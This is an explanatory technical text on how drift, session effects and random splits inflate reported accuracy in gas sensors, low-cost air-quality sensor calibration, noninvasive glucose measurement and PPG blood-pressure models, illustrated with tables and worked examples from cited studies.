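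The pattern a gas produces changes over time, even at the same concentration and under the same conditions, which is called sensor drift. *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) attributes drift mostly to ageing, in which the film's surface reorganises, and to poisoning, in which substances from earlier measurements stay bound to it. Humidity, temperature and pressure also affect the readings. Recordings from the same session therefore tend to share an offset, as wheat samples from one delivery did in the simple model. Drift can also change how strongly a sensor responds to a gas.

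### The wind-tunnel recordings

Vergara and colleagues published the recordings in 2013. They placed nine boards, each with eight sensors, across a wind tunnel and released one of ten gases upstream. They planned 20 repeats of every combination of the ten gases, six distances from the inlet, three wind speeds and five sensor voltages, or 18,000 recordings in total. The work took 16 months. Each recording lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. The fan cleared the tunnel for two minutes before and after each recording.

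Dennler and colleagues read the recording times from the file names and found that Vergara and colleagues had measured each gas in its own period, often weeks away from the next gas. A few periods overlapped, such as those for ammonia, carbon monoxide and toluene, but the gases never alternated from one recording to the next. The original article mentions "a random order", which readers could easily have thought applied to the gases too.

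The readings before release differed between sessions, so Dennler and colleagues tested whether a linear support vector machine could identify the gas from these readings alone. They used seven sensors on one board and kept only the recordings at one distance, wind speed and voltage, about 200 in total and 20 per gas. They trained the classifier on a random 80% of the recordings, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this ten times. They did this separately for successive points in the recording. On average, each test recording had about 16 others of the same gas in the training set, all from the same period.

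The 94.3% accuracy came from the first tenth of a second of the recording, about 20 seconds before the gas was released. Guessing would have given 10%. From second 40 onwards the accuracy was 100%, and a developer who looked only at that part of the recording would have had no reason to doubt that figure.

Testing a model on a signal that cannot contain the answer can detect this problem, often without new measurements. A similar check on blood glucose calibrations, described below, used simulated spectra that contained no glucose. The shuffling test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used on voice recordings would not have worked here, because swapping the names of the gases between whole stretches of time only relabels the stretches. The classifier would have scored just as well with the wrong names.

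Gas from earlier recordings may have affected the readings taken before release. Nearly every toluene recording followed another toluene recording, and Dennler and colleagues suspect that slow recovery from earlier exposures contributed to the drift. The classifier could therefore have detected a real trace of toluene from the previous recording. An instrument in use will not usually have been exposed to the same gas a few minutes earlier.

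### Subtracting the baseline

Engineers commonly correct for drift by subtracting the sensor's reading at the start of each recording. Dennler and colleagues repeated their test with this correction. They then ran the test, with and without the correction, on a smaller data set that they expected drift to affect least. It contained only methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara and colleagues had measured close together in time. Dennler and colleagues also left out the sensor that drifted most and used a board that drifted less.

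| Recordings | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy before release | Accuracy later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gases, raw | 10% | 94.3% at the start | 100% from 40 s |
| Ten gases, baseline subtracted | 10% | at chance at 0 s, clearly above it by 5 s | about 80% at 35 s, near 100% at 40 s |
| Three gases, raw | 33% | about 75% | only very slightly higher |
| Three gases, baseline subtracted | 33% | slightly above chance | slowly rising to slightly above 60% |

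To see why subtraction failed for the ten gases, suppose that a sensor's reading t seconds into a recording is

reading = a + st + response to the gas

Here a is the starting level and s is the rate at which the reading drifts during the recording. Subtracting the first reading removes a but leaves st. At the start st is zero, so the classifier does no better than chance. As t grows, differences in s between sessions become easier to distinguish from noise, and accuracy rises even though no gas is present.

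The 80% figure at 35 seconds is weaker evidence than it looks, because some gas may already have reached the sensors. It comes 15 seconds after release, and Dennler and colleagues assume that the gas arrived between seconds 30 and 40. At the wind speed they chose, 0.21 metres per second, air travels about three metres in 15 seconds, and the tunnel was only 2.5 metres long. The result at 5 seconds does not have this problem, because it came before the release.

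With the three gases, the classifier was nearly as accurate on raw readings taken without gas as on those taken with it, so it was relying mainly on drift. After subtraction, its accuracy stayed near chance until the gas was released and then rose, as it should in a sound experiment. Dennler and colleagues conclude that this subset is suitable for comparing classifiers.

The 60% is still a rough estimate of how well these sensors distinguish the three gases. It is based on about 60 recordings, so its standard error is about six percentage points. The chosen board was slightly to the side of the gas stream, which probably made the task harder, but the split was still random, which could have raised the accuracy. A test before release also cannot detect drift in how strongly the sensors respond to gas. If they responded 10% more strongly during the ethylene recordings, for example, the difference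 would appear only once the gas arrived, and the classifier could use it to recognise ethylene.

### When the batch coincides with the answer

A blocked split can't correct the problem in these data, because holding out the weeks in which Vergara and colleagues measured toluene leaves the model no toluene to learn from. The grain cooperative's data had the same problem, because it scanned its high- and low-protein wheat on different days.

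Suppose a sensor's average reading is the sum of a gas effect G and a session effect S. If toluene appears in only one session, the recordings determine only G + S. For example, G = 5 and S = 2 fit the recordings as well as G = 2 and S = 5. Regrouping the recordings cannot separate the two effects. That would require recordings of toluene in another session or of another gas in the same session.

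Vergara and colleagues made the 300 recordings for each gas and distance close together in time, so holding out one of the six distances would separate the test recordings from the recordings closest to them in time. But the closest remaining training recordings would usually still be of the same gas, so this split would remove only part of the problem.

Marco (2014), in *The need for external validation in machine olfaction*, gives the example of researchers who test the breath of ten lung cancer patients in one month and ten healthy people two months later. They cannot tell whether the sensors detected the disease or the date. A less extreme imbalance can also inflate the accuracy. Suppose that eight of the ten people tested in the first month have cancer, and three of the ten in the later month. A model that detects only the month, and guesses the more common group in each, is right for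 15 of the 20 people, or 75%. With five patients and five controls each month, it would be right half the time. Researchers can at least partly correct for the less extreme imbalance, because both groups are present in each month and can be compared within it.

Marco also describes a well-known case from outside gas sensing, a 2002 study that reported excellent detection of ovarian cancer from proteins in blood serum. The researchers had collected the healthy samples first, and later work found that one of the apparent signals of cancer came from storage time.

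### Studies that used the recordings

Dennler and colleagues found 18 publications that had used the wind-tunnel data to test gas classification. None described subtracting the baseline or taking any other step that could remove the effects of drift, though four had normalised the data. At least one reported 100% accuracy. Dennler and colleagues could not work out how much each study had overestimated its accuracy, because the studies used different parts of the data and few had shared their code. The recordings are still useful for questions that don't require the model to identify the gas, such as estimating the distance to a gas source from fluctuations in the signal.

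*A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor* (Chang, Byun and colleagues, 2023) used several deep learning models to confirm that the gases could be told apart before release. *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, 2023) re-examined one of the 18 publications, a 2020 study by Imam and Cleland whose algorithm imitates the brain's smell circuits and runs on Intel's Loihi chip. The algorithm appeared to recognise toluene robustly at 90 seconds, but it did equally well at 15 seconds, before the gas was released.

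A second problem with that study was that Imam and Cleland ran most of their tests on the training recordings, with 60% of the values replaced by noise. The other 40% were identical in training and test, so the two sets were even more closely related than two scans of one fruit. An eight-line lookup program that picked the stored recording with the most matching values did as well as their algorithm or better. When the 2023 team trained the algorithm on one repeat of each gas and tested it on another, it could not identify the gases in noisy recordings. After baseline subtraction, it failed even without added noise.

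Some researchers still use random splits despite the warnings. In *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) trained on a random 60% of the recordings of six gases and reported accuracies of 0.9998 to 1.0000 for their own and competing methods. They do not cite the 2022 analysis. Their main aim was to detect gases absent from training, and their best model flagged 99.57% of these recordings with a false alarm rate of 5%. The flaw affects this result too, because the new gases were recorded in weeks that were also absent from training, and the model may have been detecting the change of week. They also describe the method as robust across distances from the source, but in each experiment they trained and tested at the same distance.

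### Ten batches over three years

An earlier data set, which Vergara and colleagues published in 2012, is much better suited to measuring the effect of drift. It has 13,910 measurements of six gases by 16 metal oxide sensors, collected over 36 months and divided into ten consecutive batches. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response, so a model receives 128 numbers per measurement. Every batch contains several gases, so a developer can hold out a whole batch and still have examples of each gas for training. Gas and batch are still partly linked, because toluene is missing from batches 3 to 5 and, according to *Anchor PCA* (2026), the proportions of the gases vary a good deal, with only the last batch balanced.

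Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Using context to make gas classifiers robust to sensor drift*, removed toluene from the data and predicted each batch from all the earlier ones. They compared a plain neural network with two methods designed to cope with drift. One was an ensemble of support vector machines, each trained on a single earlier batch and weighted by its accuracy on the most recent of those batches. The other was a network that also received labelled samples from earlier batches, so that it could estimate the current state of the sensors.

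| Test batch | Plain network | Ensemble | Network with earlier samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The plain network classified only 52% of batch 6 correctly, while the ensemble reached 95%. The ranking reversed on batch 8. Warner and colleagues emphasise the third method's higher average, but most of its advantage over the plain network comes from batch 6. Without that batch, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.88. As with the mango seasons, one test period can decide which model appears better.

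*Sensor-Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.9% over the ten batches when its neural network was trained and tested on random parts of the same batch. The error rate was therefore about 2%, compared with 16% for Warner and colleagues' plain network on later batches.

Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, held out each batch in turn and trained on the other nine, leaving one gas out of training each time. Their classifiers identified the remaining five gases with an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.89. Their test was easier than Warner and colleagues' in one respect, because they also trained on batches from after the test batch.

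Models thus made roughly five to eight times as many mistakes on a new batch as on random samples from a known one. The comparison is approximate because the three studies used different models and did not all include the same gases. Having less training data is unlikely to explain the gap, since the models tested within a batch had the least data to learn from. The gap reflects both the benefit of testing on samples related to the training data and real change in the sensors, and these results do not separate the two.

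### Marco's case for later test data

For years, electronic noses succeeded in the laboratory but nobody could repeat the results in real settings, and Marco blamed weak validation for much of this. He mainly demanded that the final test data be collected after the calibration data, because a working instrument only measures samples collected after its calibration. Random splits, cross-validation and the bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) don't meet this requirement, because the model is trained on measurements made after the test samples. Marco accepted these methods for choosing a model but not for reporting its performance, and even for choosing a model he preferred to leave out whole blocks, such as all the measurements from one day or at one humidity.

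The argument is sound for any instrument whose sensors drift, but it doesn't establish how much later the test should be. Warner and colleagues trained simple classifiers on batch 4 or batch 7 alone and found that accuracy was high on neighbouring batches and lower on batches measured further away in time. A test after two years would therefore underestimate the accuracy of an instrument that its owner recalibrates every month. Marco suggests reporting how long a model remains usable, which is more informative than a single later test. He also wants researchers to test their models after replacing a sensor and on a second, nominally identical instrument.

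Testing on later batches is now established practice with the 2012 data, but the tests do not always match real use. The knowledge distillation study predicted each batch from the earlier ones, then randomly divided the new batch into halves, one for tuning and one for testing. It repeated the division 30 times and chose the settings with the best average accuracy on the tuning halves. Over 30 divisions, practically every measurement falls into a tuning half at least once, so the labels of the whole test batch influenced the settings. An owner whose instrument has just drifted would not have those labels. The study's significance tests on the 30 divisions have the same limit as the one on the 2018 mangoes, since they cannot account for differences between batches.

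Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals to quantify the drift, and presenting the gases in random order. If random order isn't feasible, they recommend recording each gas in several sessions at different times and keeping the sessions apart when splitting the data. They also recommend publishing the temperature, humidity and exact time of every recording. The flaw would have been much harder to find if Vergara and colleagues had not published their recording times.

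Siwek and colleagues used an electronic nose to identify five root pathogens on acorns, with uninfected samples as a sixth class. Each class had 330 readings from 15 jars, about 22 per jar. They divided the data file into consecutive blocks to keep neighbouring readings together, and their classifiers reached accuracies of 0.986 to 0.996. But the file does not identify the jars, and its order may not match the order of measurement, so readings from one jar may be in both the training and test sets. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot correct this, because the acorns no longer exist.

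## Low-cost air sensors: new weeks, new places and new units

Official air monitors are accurate but expensive, so most cities have only a few. Researchers and community groups fill the gaps with sensors that cost less than about $2,500. These sensors drift, like the gas sensors in the wind tunnel, and outdoors they also respond to the weather and to gases they aren't meant to measure. Most sensors for fine particles (PM2.5, particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) measure scattered light, so they overestimate pollution in humid air, where the particles take up water and grow.

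Owners correct these errors by co-location. They place the low-cost sensor beside an official monitor and train a calibration model to reproduce the monitor's readings from the sensor's signal, the temperature and the humidity, often with signals from sensors for other gases. In the Breathe London network, a typical co-location lasted 7 to 14 days, according to the environmental group EDF. Owners then apply the model to weeks outside the training data, usually at a new place, such as a school or street, and sometimes to a sensor that has never stood beside an official monitor. A random split of the co-location data doesn't test how the model performs in new weeks, at new places or on new sensors.

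### Leakage between neighbouring hours

Suppose a sensor's errors have a variance of 1, and the correlation between the errors in one hour and the next is ρ. If a model could copy the error from a neighbouring hour and subtract it, the remaining error would have a variance of

1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, the variance is 0.10, so the RMSE falls to 0.32 of its original value. Averaging the errors of the hours before and after would reduce it to 0.23, if the correlation falls by the same factor with each additional hour. In a random split with 80% of the hours in training, 96% of the test hours have at least one neighbour in the training set and 64% have both. The reported error could therefore be less than a third of the error in a new week.

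A model can benefit from this only if its inputs indicate which hours are neighbours and it is flexible enough to fit them separately from the rest of the data. Temperature, humidity and air pressure change slowly, so the training hours most similar to 3 pm on a certain Tuesday are often 2 pm and 4 pm on the same day. A random forest can group these hours together and predict values close to their reference values. Adding the date as an input makes this grouping easier. A linear regression with six inputs has only seven coefficients for the whole data set, so it cannot fit that Tuesday separately. If the errors are independent from hour to hour, the errors in neighbouring hours don't help any model predict the error at 3 pm.

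When the test set is a continuous block of time, most test points have no close neighbours in the training data. In the example, errors 24 hours apart have a correlation of 0.29, and even the best use of that correlation would lower the RMSE by only 4%. Real errors often follow a daily cycle and can stay correlated for longer.

### Separating time, place and unit

A sensor cannot be in two places at once, so moving it also changes the date of the measurements. To separate the effect of place from the effect of date, a developer has to test several sensors in the same later weeks.

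| Test | Calibration | Test in the later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| New weeks | sensor A at site 1 | sensor A, still at site 1 |
| New weeks and new place | sensor B at site 1 | sensor B, moved to site 2 |
| New weeks and new unit | sensor A at site 1 | sensor C at site 1, with A's model |

Averaged over enough sensors, the difference between A and B measures the effect of moving, and the difference between A and C measures the effect of using another unit's model. Site 2 might be a harder place to measure. The developer can check this by calibrating some sensors at site 2 and testing them there in the same weeks.

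### New weeks in Denver

deSouza, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating networks of low-cost air quality sensors*, compared 21 models for PM2.5 sensors in Denver. The network had 24 sensors, most of them outside schools, and some stood beside official monitors at five sites. One set of models learned from the first two weeks of January 2021 and another from those two weeks plus two in May. The researchers then applied the models to the same sites from January to September. The errors below are in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

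| Model | January weeks only | January model, all nine months | January and May weeks only | January and May model, all nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Straight line, sensor reading only | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Regression with a curved humidity term | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Regression with all products of four inputs | 2.8 | 33.0 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
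| Random forest | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Random forest with dew point and time of day | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

The figures for the co-location weeks, which come from the supplement by deSouza and colleagues, appear to be errors on the data used to fit the models. An owner relying on them would have chosen a random forest, but the straight line was more accurate over nine months. The regression with all products did far worse than no correction. It multiplies the sensor reading by temperature, humidity and dew point, and its 15 weights were fitted to winter data, so it extrapolated badly in summer. Data from two weeks in May removed most of that error but still left the model slightly worse than the raw readings.

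The article also reports an error of only 1.48 µg/m³ for a forest trained on all nine months, compared with 3.42 for the straight line. Although the table mentions leave-one-site-out cross-validation, 1.48 is probably the error on the training data, not the error at new sites. According to the supplement, the researchers used cross-validation to choose the models' settings. Choosing them by leaving out three-week periods instead also gave an error of 1.48, and such a close match would be unlikely if the two errors had been measured on held-out data.

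In a separate analysis, the researchers held out sites and three-week periods, and plotted the errors but did not tabulate them. Among models trained on the full nine months, the complex ones did not perform significantly better than the simple ones on the held-out data, but five sites are too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Leaving out a site is also an easy test in Denver, because pollution rises and falls almost together across the city and the training data still contain the other sites' readings from the same hours. In the supplement, the researchers consider leaving out dates more robust for this reason.

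The choice of calibration model and training period affects which sensor appears most polluted. Across 89 combinations of the two, an average of 4.4 different sensors ranked first in any given hour.

A single block of test weeks can also mislead. In *Evaluating machine learning model performance in a two-step colocation process*, Frischmon, Porter and colleagues calibrated sensors for volatile organic compounds in Los Angeles and tested them on two continuous blocks, each covering 10% of the data. They repeated this 20 times with different starting points. The typical RMSE was 40 to 50 parts per billion (ppb), but it varied by 25 to 35 ppb with the choice of blocks, which mattered more than the choice of model. The RMSE varied partly because some blocks contained much higher peaks of pollution than others, and such peaks were rare.

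### New sites in California

To test calibration models in new places, Vikram, Collier-Oxandale and colleagues (*Evaluating and improving the reliability of gas-phase sensor system calibrations*, 2019) put three identical sensor packages at each of three official monitoring stations and rotated them over about six months, so that each of the nine spent time at every station. Two stations were near San Diego, one in a residential area and the other close to a border crossing for lorries. The third was in Shafter, a rural town 400 kilometres to the north. Each package had sensors for nitrogen dioxide, ozone and carbon monoxide, and the models also used temperature, pressure and humidity.

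Vikram and colleagues trained a separate model for each package and held out a random 20% of its one-minute readings. They also tested the models at stations that were not in the training data. The table averages the RMSEs, in ppb, that they published for each combination of stations. For models trained at one station, the error ratio compares the error at a new station with the error at the known one.

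| Gas | Model | Known station, random minutes | New station, trained at one | New station, trained at two | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | linear regression | 6.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | two-layer network | 4.2 | 11.9 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | four-layer network | 3.5 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | random forest | 2.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
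| Ozone | linear regression | 8.2 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 1.7 |
| Ozone | two-layer network | 5.1 | 16.3 | 11.7 | 3.2 |
| Ozone | four-layer network | 4.2 | 16.1 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| Ozone | random forest | 2.7 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 5.0 |

The random forest's ozone error rose fivefold, but the forest still had the lowest average error at new stations for both gases. Its lead over linear regression was no longer large, and the neural networks had no lead left when trained at one station. None of the models was reliable at a new station. For nitrogen dioxide, even the forest had a negative R² in three of the six pairs of training and test stations.

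Vikram and colleagues attribute the forest's losses to overfitting. Its large errors at Shafter occurred at humidity levels that were common in the training data, so extrapolation in humidity cannot explain them. But Shafter could have had unfamiliar combinations of humidity, temperature and other gases, even if each was within its usual range.

The error ratios combine the effects of place, time and leakage. Each package was tested at a new station in a different period, but not in later weeks at its old station, so the effects of place and time can't be separated. The random test at the known station also allowed leakage, because 96% of the test minutes had an adjacent minute in the training set.

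Another result suggests that this leakage was large. The forest's error for nitrogen dioxide at the test station was 7.7 ppb when the researchers trained it on the other two stations, but only 2.9 ppb when they trained it on the same amount of data from all three. Vikram and colleagues take this as evidence that representative training data matter more than the algorithm. However, the training readings from the test station came from the same visit as the test readings and were often only a minute away from them, so they may have reduced the error more by being close in time than by representing conditions at the station.

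The other result comes from a network that shared data between packages, with a small correction stage for each package followed by a common model trained on all of them. The common model's training data therefore included the test station, but measured by other packages in another period. Compared with a random forest, the network reduced the error by only 0–11% for nitrogen dioxide and 6–13% for ozone. Data from the test station thus helped far less when they came from other weeks and other packages. Differences between the packages could be part of the reason, although a more flexible correction stage improved the results only slightly.

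Vikram and colleagues also suggest correcting the average error after a move, because bias grew by a larger factor than scatter. Their tables show that this would help only moderately. If each package's average error at the new station could be removed, the forest's RMSE would fall from 13.5 to 12.0 ppb for ozone and from 9.1 to 8.6 ppb for nitrogen dioxide. Linear regression would improve more, to 11.4 and 8.7 ppb, making it about as good as the forest.

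### When pollution follows the weather

Relocation can fail even without leakage or overfitting, because the training data do not represent the conditions at the new place. Suppose a sensor's signal s is the gas concentration c plus half the temperature T:

s = c + 0.5T

At the co-location site, sunny afternoons bring both heat and pollution, so the concentration c always equals 2T − 10, where T is the temperature in °C. Three different formulas therefore reproduce the official monitor's readings exactly. The owner then moves the sensor to a new place. On a cool evening there, the temperature is 10 °C and the concentration is 40, so the sensor gives a signal of 45.

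| Formula | Error at the co-location site | Prediction at the new site (true value 40) |
|---|---|---|
| c = s − 0.5T | 0 | 40 |
| c = 0.8s − 2 | 0 | 34 |
| c = 2T − 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last formula depends only on temperature. Testing it on later weeks at the same site would not reveal the problem if heat and pollution still rose together. No algorithm can choose the correct formula from these data, because the two rose together throughout. Similarly, no algorithm could separate the effect of the gas from that of the session when each gas had its own weeks in the wind tunnel. A model can also use some pollutants to predict another. On a busy street, traffic produces carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and benzene together, so a model can predict benzene well for a device that has no benzene sensor. It would fail near a factory that emitted only one of the three.

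The remedy is to co-locate under conditions that break these patterns, such as hot days with clean air and cold days with pollution. Several sites will usually provide more such conditions than a longer stay at one. In California, adding a second training station reduced the forest's error at the third by about 16% for nitrogen dioxide and 17% for ozone, without increasing the total amount of training data.

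A narrow range of conditions also makes the test too easy. In the Helsinki thesis *Evaluation of calibration techniques in low-cost air quality sensing*, Aula (2019) found errors up to 85% lower when the training and test data came from similar pollution levels than when they covered diverse levels. Part of this difference is unavoidable because a model's errors tend to be smaller when the concentration hardly varies.

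### New units

Sensors of the same make respond differently, so a model trained on one may give wrong readings on another. In *Calibrating networks of low-cost air quality sensors*, leaving out a site usually also left out its only sensor, so the test mixed the effects of a new place and a new unit. One Denver site had three sensors side by side, but deSouza and colleagues kept only one for training, to balance the sites. Testing the model on the other two would have isolated the effect of a new unit. The three sensors' readings were closely correlated (0.98), but correlation is unaffected by offsets. Two of the sensors ran for about 5,800 hours each and averaged 14 and 12 µg/m³.

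Pooling data from many sensors can make a model less dependent on the quirks of any one sensor. Vikram and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Malings and colleagues in which pooled models were slightly less accurate than models for individual sensors in the initial calibration but more consistent at new sites.

Another approach is to calibrate the sensors against each other. Frischmon and colleagues left one device beside official instruments for five months while the others worked at field sites. They put all the devices together for five days before this period and ten days after it, and used the data from those days to fit a linear correction for each sensor, with an offset, a slope and a term for drift over time. The corrected field devices could then use the model from the device beside the official instruments. That device had been exposed to similar winter weather.

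On the days used to fit it, the correction raised the lowest correlation between a field device's signal and that of the calibrated device from 0.87 to 0.96. The field devices never stood beside an official monitor, so their error in parts per billion is unknown. The published RMSE of 4 to 6 ppb for nitrogen dioxide applies only to the calibrated device. Placing one corrected field device beside the official monitor for a few weeks would make it possible to measure that device's error.

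### How long to co-locate and how often to recalibrate

Extending the co-location beyond about six weeks improves the calibration less and less for fine particles, ozone, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. The range of weather during the co-location also matters, as the Denver results with two weeks in May showed. Even a long co-location becomes outdated when the sensor ages or the season changes.

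In *Recalibration of low-cost O3 and PM2.5 sensors*, Gäbel and Hertig (2026) kept two identical sensor boxes beside a monitoring station in Augsburg, Germany, for a year. They trained four types of model on the first five months, January to June 2022, and tested them on the following seven.

| Pollutant | RMSE in the training months | RMSE in the later months |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone (ppb) | 0.80–4.35 | 3.62–5.84 |
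| PM2.5 (µg/m³) | 1.45–2.51 | 2.04–3.02 |

The ranges cover both boxes and all the models. The later errors were still moderate, probably because the five months of training included both winter and early summer and the boxes stayed in the same place.

Gäbel and Hertig then simulated a rotation in which one box measures in the field while the other stands beside the station. The boxes swap places every one, two or three months, and each return to the station adds training data. Monthly swaps worked best. With regular recalibration, some models met the European uncertainty requirement for indicative measurements, which can supplement official ones. However, every location needs two boxes.

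Each model learned from all of its box's periods at the station, including those after the month being tested, which is reasonable for correcting an archive at the end of the year. For live readings, the developer should train only on earlier months, and the error would probably be somewhat higher. Both boxes stayed in Augsburg throughout, so the recommended monthly interval was not tested at a new place.

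Gäbel and Hertig also cite evidence on much older calibrations. Kim and colleagues calibrated nitrogen dioxide sensors for six months and returned them to the same site a year and a half later. The original calibration was then significantly less accurate. Li and colleagues found signs that such sensors can malfunction after only 200 days.

In Denver, refitting the straight line every week reduced its error from 3.42 to 3.01 µg/m³. This is weak evidence for weekly recalibration, because each line was tested on the same week it was fitted to. Fitting a separate line to each week always lowers error measured this way, even if the sensors have not changed.

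Updating a calibration frequently does not ensure that it works at another site. *Calibration of low cost NO2 sensors in an urban air quality network* compared ways of updating a calibration over a year at two sites that had official monitors. Two methods with daily updates reduced the RMSE by 21–46% at the site used for calibration, but not at the other. The article attributes this to individual sensors responding differently to their surroundings, and recommends recalibrating each sensor individually and regularly.

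### What official test protocols require

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) have published protocols for testing low-cost air sensors. As Gäbel and Hertig describe them, the EPA's protocols set targets for RMSE, R², the slope and intercept of a line fitted to the readings, and the agreement between identical devices. The RMSE should be at most 5 ppb for hourly ozone and 7 µg/m³ for daily PM2.5. A test period lasts 30 days and should include at least one hour with 60 ppb of ozone or one day with 25 µg/m³ of PM2.5, so that a manufacturer cannot test only in clean air.

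CEN's specifications sort sensors into three classes by their relative uncertainty at the legal limit for each pollutant. Class 1 sensors are suitable for indicative measurements, class 2 for rougher official estimates, and class 3 for uses outside regulation, such as education and citizen science. CEN also requires tests at more than one kind of site. For nitrogen dioxide, for example, sensors must be tested both beside traffic and away from it. This test is more demanding than Gäbel and Hertig's, which used one site.

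Whether a sensor meets a target can depend on the test data. In Augsburg, every ozone model met the EPA's 5 ppb target in the training months, but some missed it in the following seven months. A sensor could therefore pass a 30-day test soon after calibration but fail later in the year.

The RMSE target for PM2.5 is easy to meet where the air is fairly clean. The uncorrected Denver sensors had an hourly RMSE of 6.5 µg/m³, below the target of 7, and averaging over complete days cannot increase the RMSE. The sensors might still have missed the targets for slope or intercept.

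## Blood glucose and blood pressure: new days and new people

By 1998, researchers had published several reports of measuring blood glucose through the skin with near-infrared light. Such a meter would spare people with diabetes from pricking their fingers. But glucose absorbs much less of the light than the water, fat and protein around it, so a small change in the instrument or the skin can affect the measurement more than glucose does. If that change happens to track a volunteer's glucose for a few hours, a calibration model can learn it instead of the glucose signal.

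### Glucose readings from samples without glucose

In *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra* (1998), Arnold, Burmeister and Small tested whether the published results required any glucose. They recorded spectra of laboratory samples that imitated human tissue but deliberately contained no glucose. Water and fat are enough for a fairly realistic imitation. *Phantoms for Noninvasive Blood Glucose Sensing with Near Infrared Transmission Spectroscopy*, by Burmeister, Chung and Arnold, simulated spectra of human webbing tissue 6.7 millimetres thick with 5.0 to 6.4 millimetres of water and 1.4 to 4.2 millimetres of fat.

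Arnold and colleagues then assigned an invented glucose value to each successive spectrum and trained PLS models to predict it. The models failed, as they should, when the values were assigned at random, but appeared to work when the values followed a course over time. Their prediction errors were then essentially the same as those that others had published as evidence of success. Arnold and colleagues attribute the apparent success to a chance correlation over time between the assigned values and an uncontrolled experimental condition.

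For example, suppose a volunteer drinks a sugar solution, and blood glucose rises from 5 to 10 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) in an hour and falls back to 5 in the next hour. After t hours it is 5 + 10t − 5t². If the lamp warms up and raises one part of the spectrum by t, and the skin under the probe changes and raises another part by t², the formula 5 + 10 × lamp − 5 × skin gives the correct glucose value throughout the two hours.

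| Time (hours) | Lamp | Skin | Glucose after the drink | Prediction on either day | Glucose on a fasting day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A random split of the first day gives an error of zero. Training on the first hour and testing on the second also gives an error of zero, because both drifts continue along the same curves. Real drifts are less regular, so a test on the second hour would probably reveal part of the problem. The clearest test is a day on which glucose takes a different course, such as the fasting day, when the model predicts a rise to 10 mmol/L that does not occur.

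As with the gases that a classifier identified before their release, the developer has to break the link between glucose and time. Laboratory samples can be measured in random order, but a person's blood glucose always changes gradually. The developer therefore needs data from several days on which glucose follows different courses, such as an early rise, a late rise and no rise, and should hold out whole days for testing. The developer can also repeat the phantom experiment on the same instrument, by scanning glucose-free samples for as long as the volunteer's session lasted and assigning them the volunteer's glucose values. A real calibration has to perform clearly better than one built on these glucose-free samples.

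The experiment shows that the published models' errors were not evidence that the models had measured glucose, though it does not prove that the models ignored it.

### How a model learns a person's usual pressure

Smartwatches and hospital finger clips shine light into the skin and record how the blood volume changes with each heartbeat. Many developers try to estimate blood pressure from the resulting curve, called a photoplethysmogram (PPG), which would make the inflatable cuff unnecessary. But PPG does not measure pressure directly. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, explain that the shape of the pulse also depends on the stiffness of the arteries, the temperature and the contact between sensor and skin. The relation between pulse shape and pressure therefore differs from person to person and drifts over time.

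Developers usually cut long recordings into windows of about ten seconds. Suppose one patient's systolic pressure, the peak during each heartbeat, stays near 105 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and another's stays near 150. A random split puts many windows from both patients in the training set. The model can then recognise each patient's pulse and return 105 or 150 without learning how a change in pressure alters the pulse. A model that does this will miss a sudden rise in the first patient's pressure, and it has learned no such value for a new patient.

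Overlapping windows make the test even easier. *From PPG to Blood Pressure at the Edge*, a 2026 study, cut 500 recordings into 129,276 windows, each sharing 75% of its length with the next, and randomly assigned 70% of them to training. Each window overlaps six others, so the chance that a test window overlaps at least one training window is 1 − 0.3⁶, or 99.9%. The study guarded against identical segments appearing in both sets, but neighbouring windows overlap without being identical.

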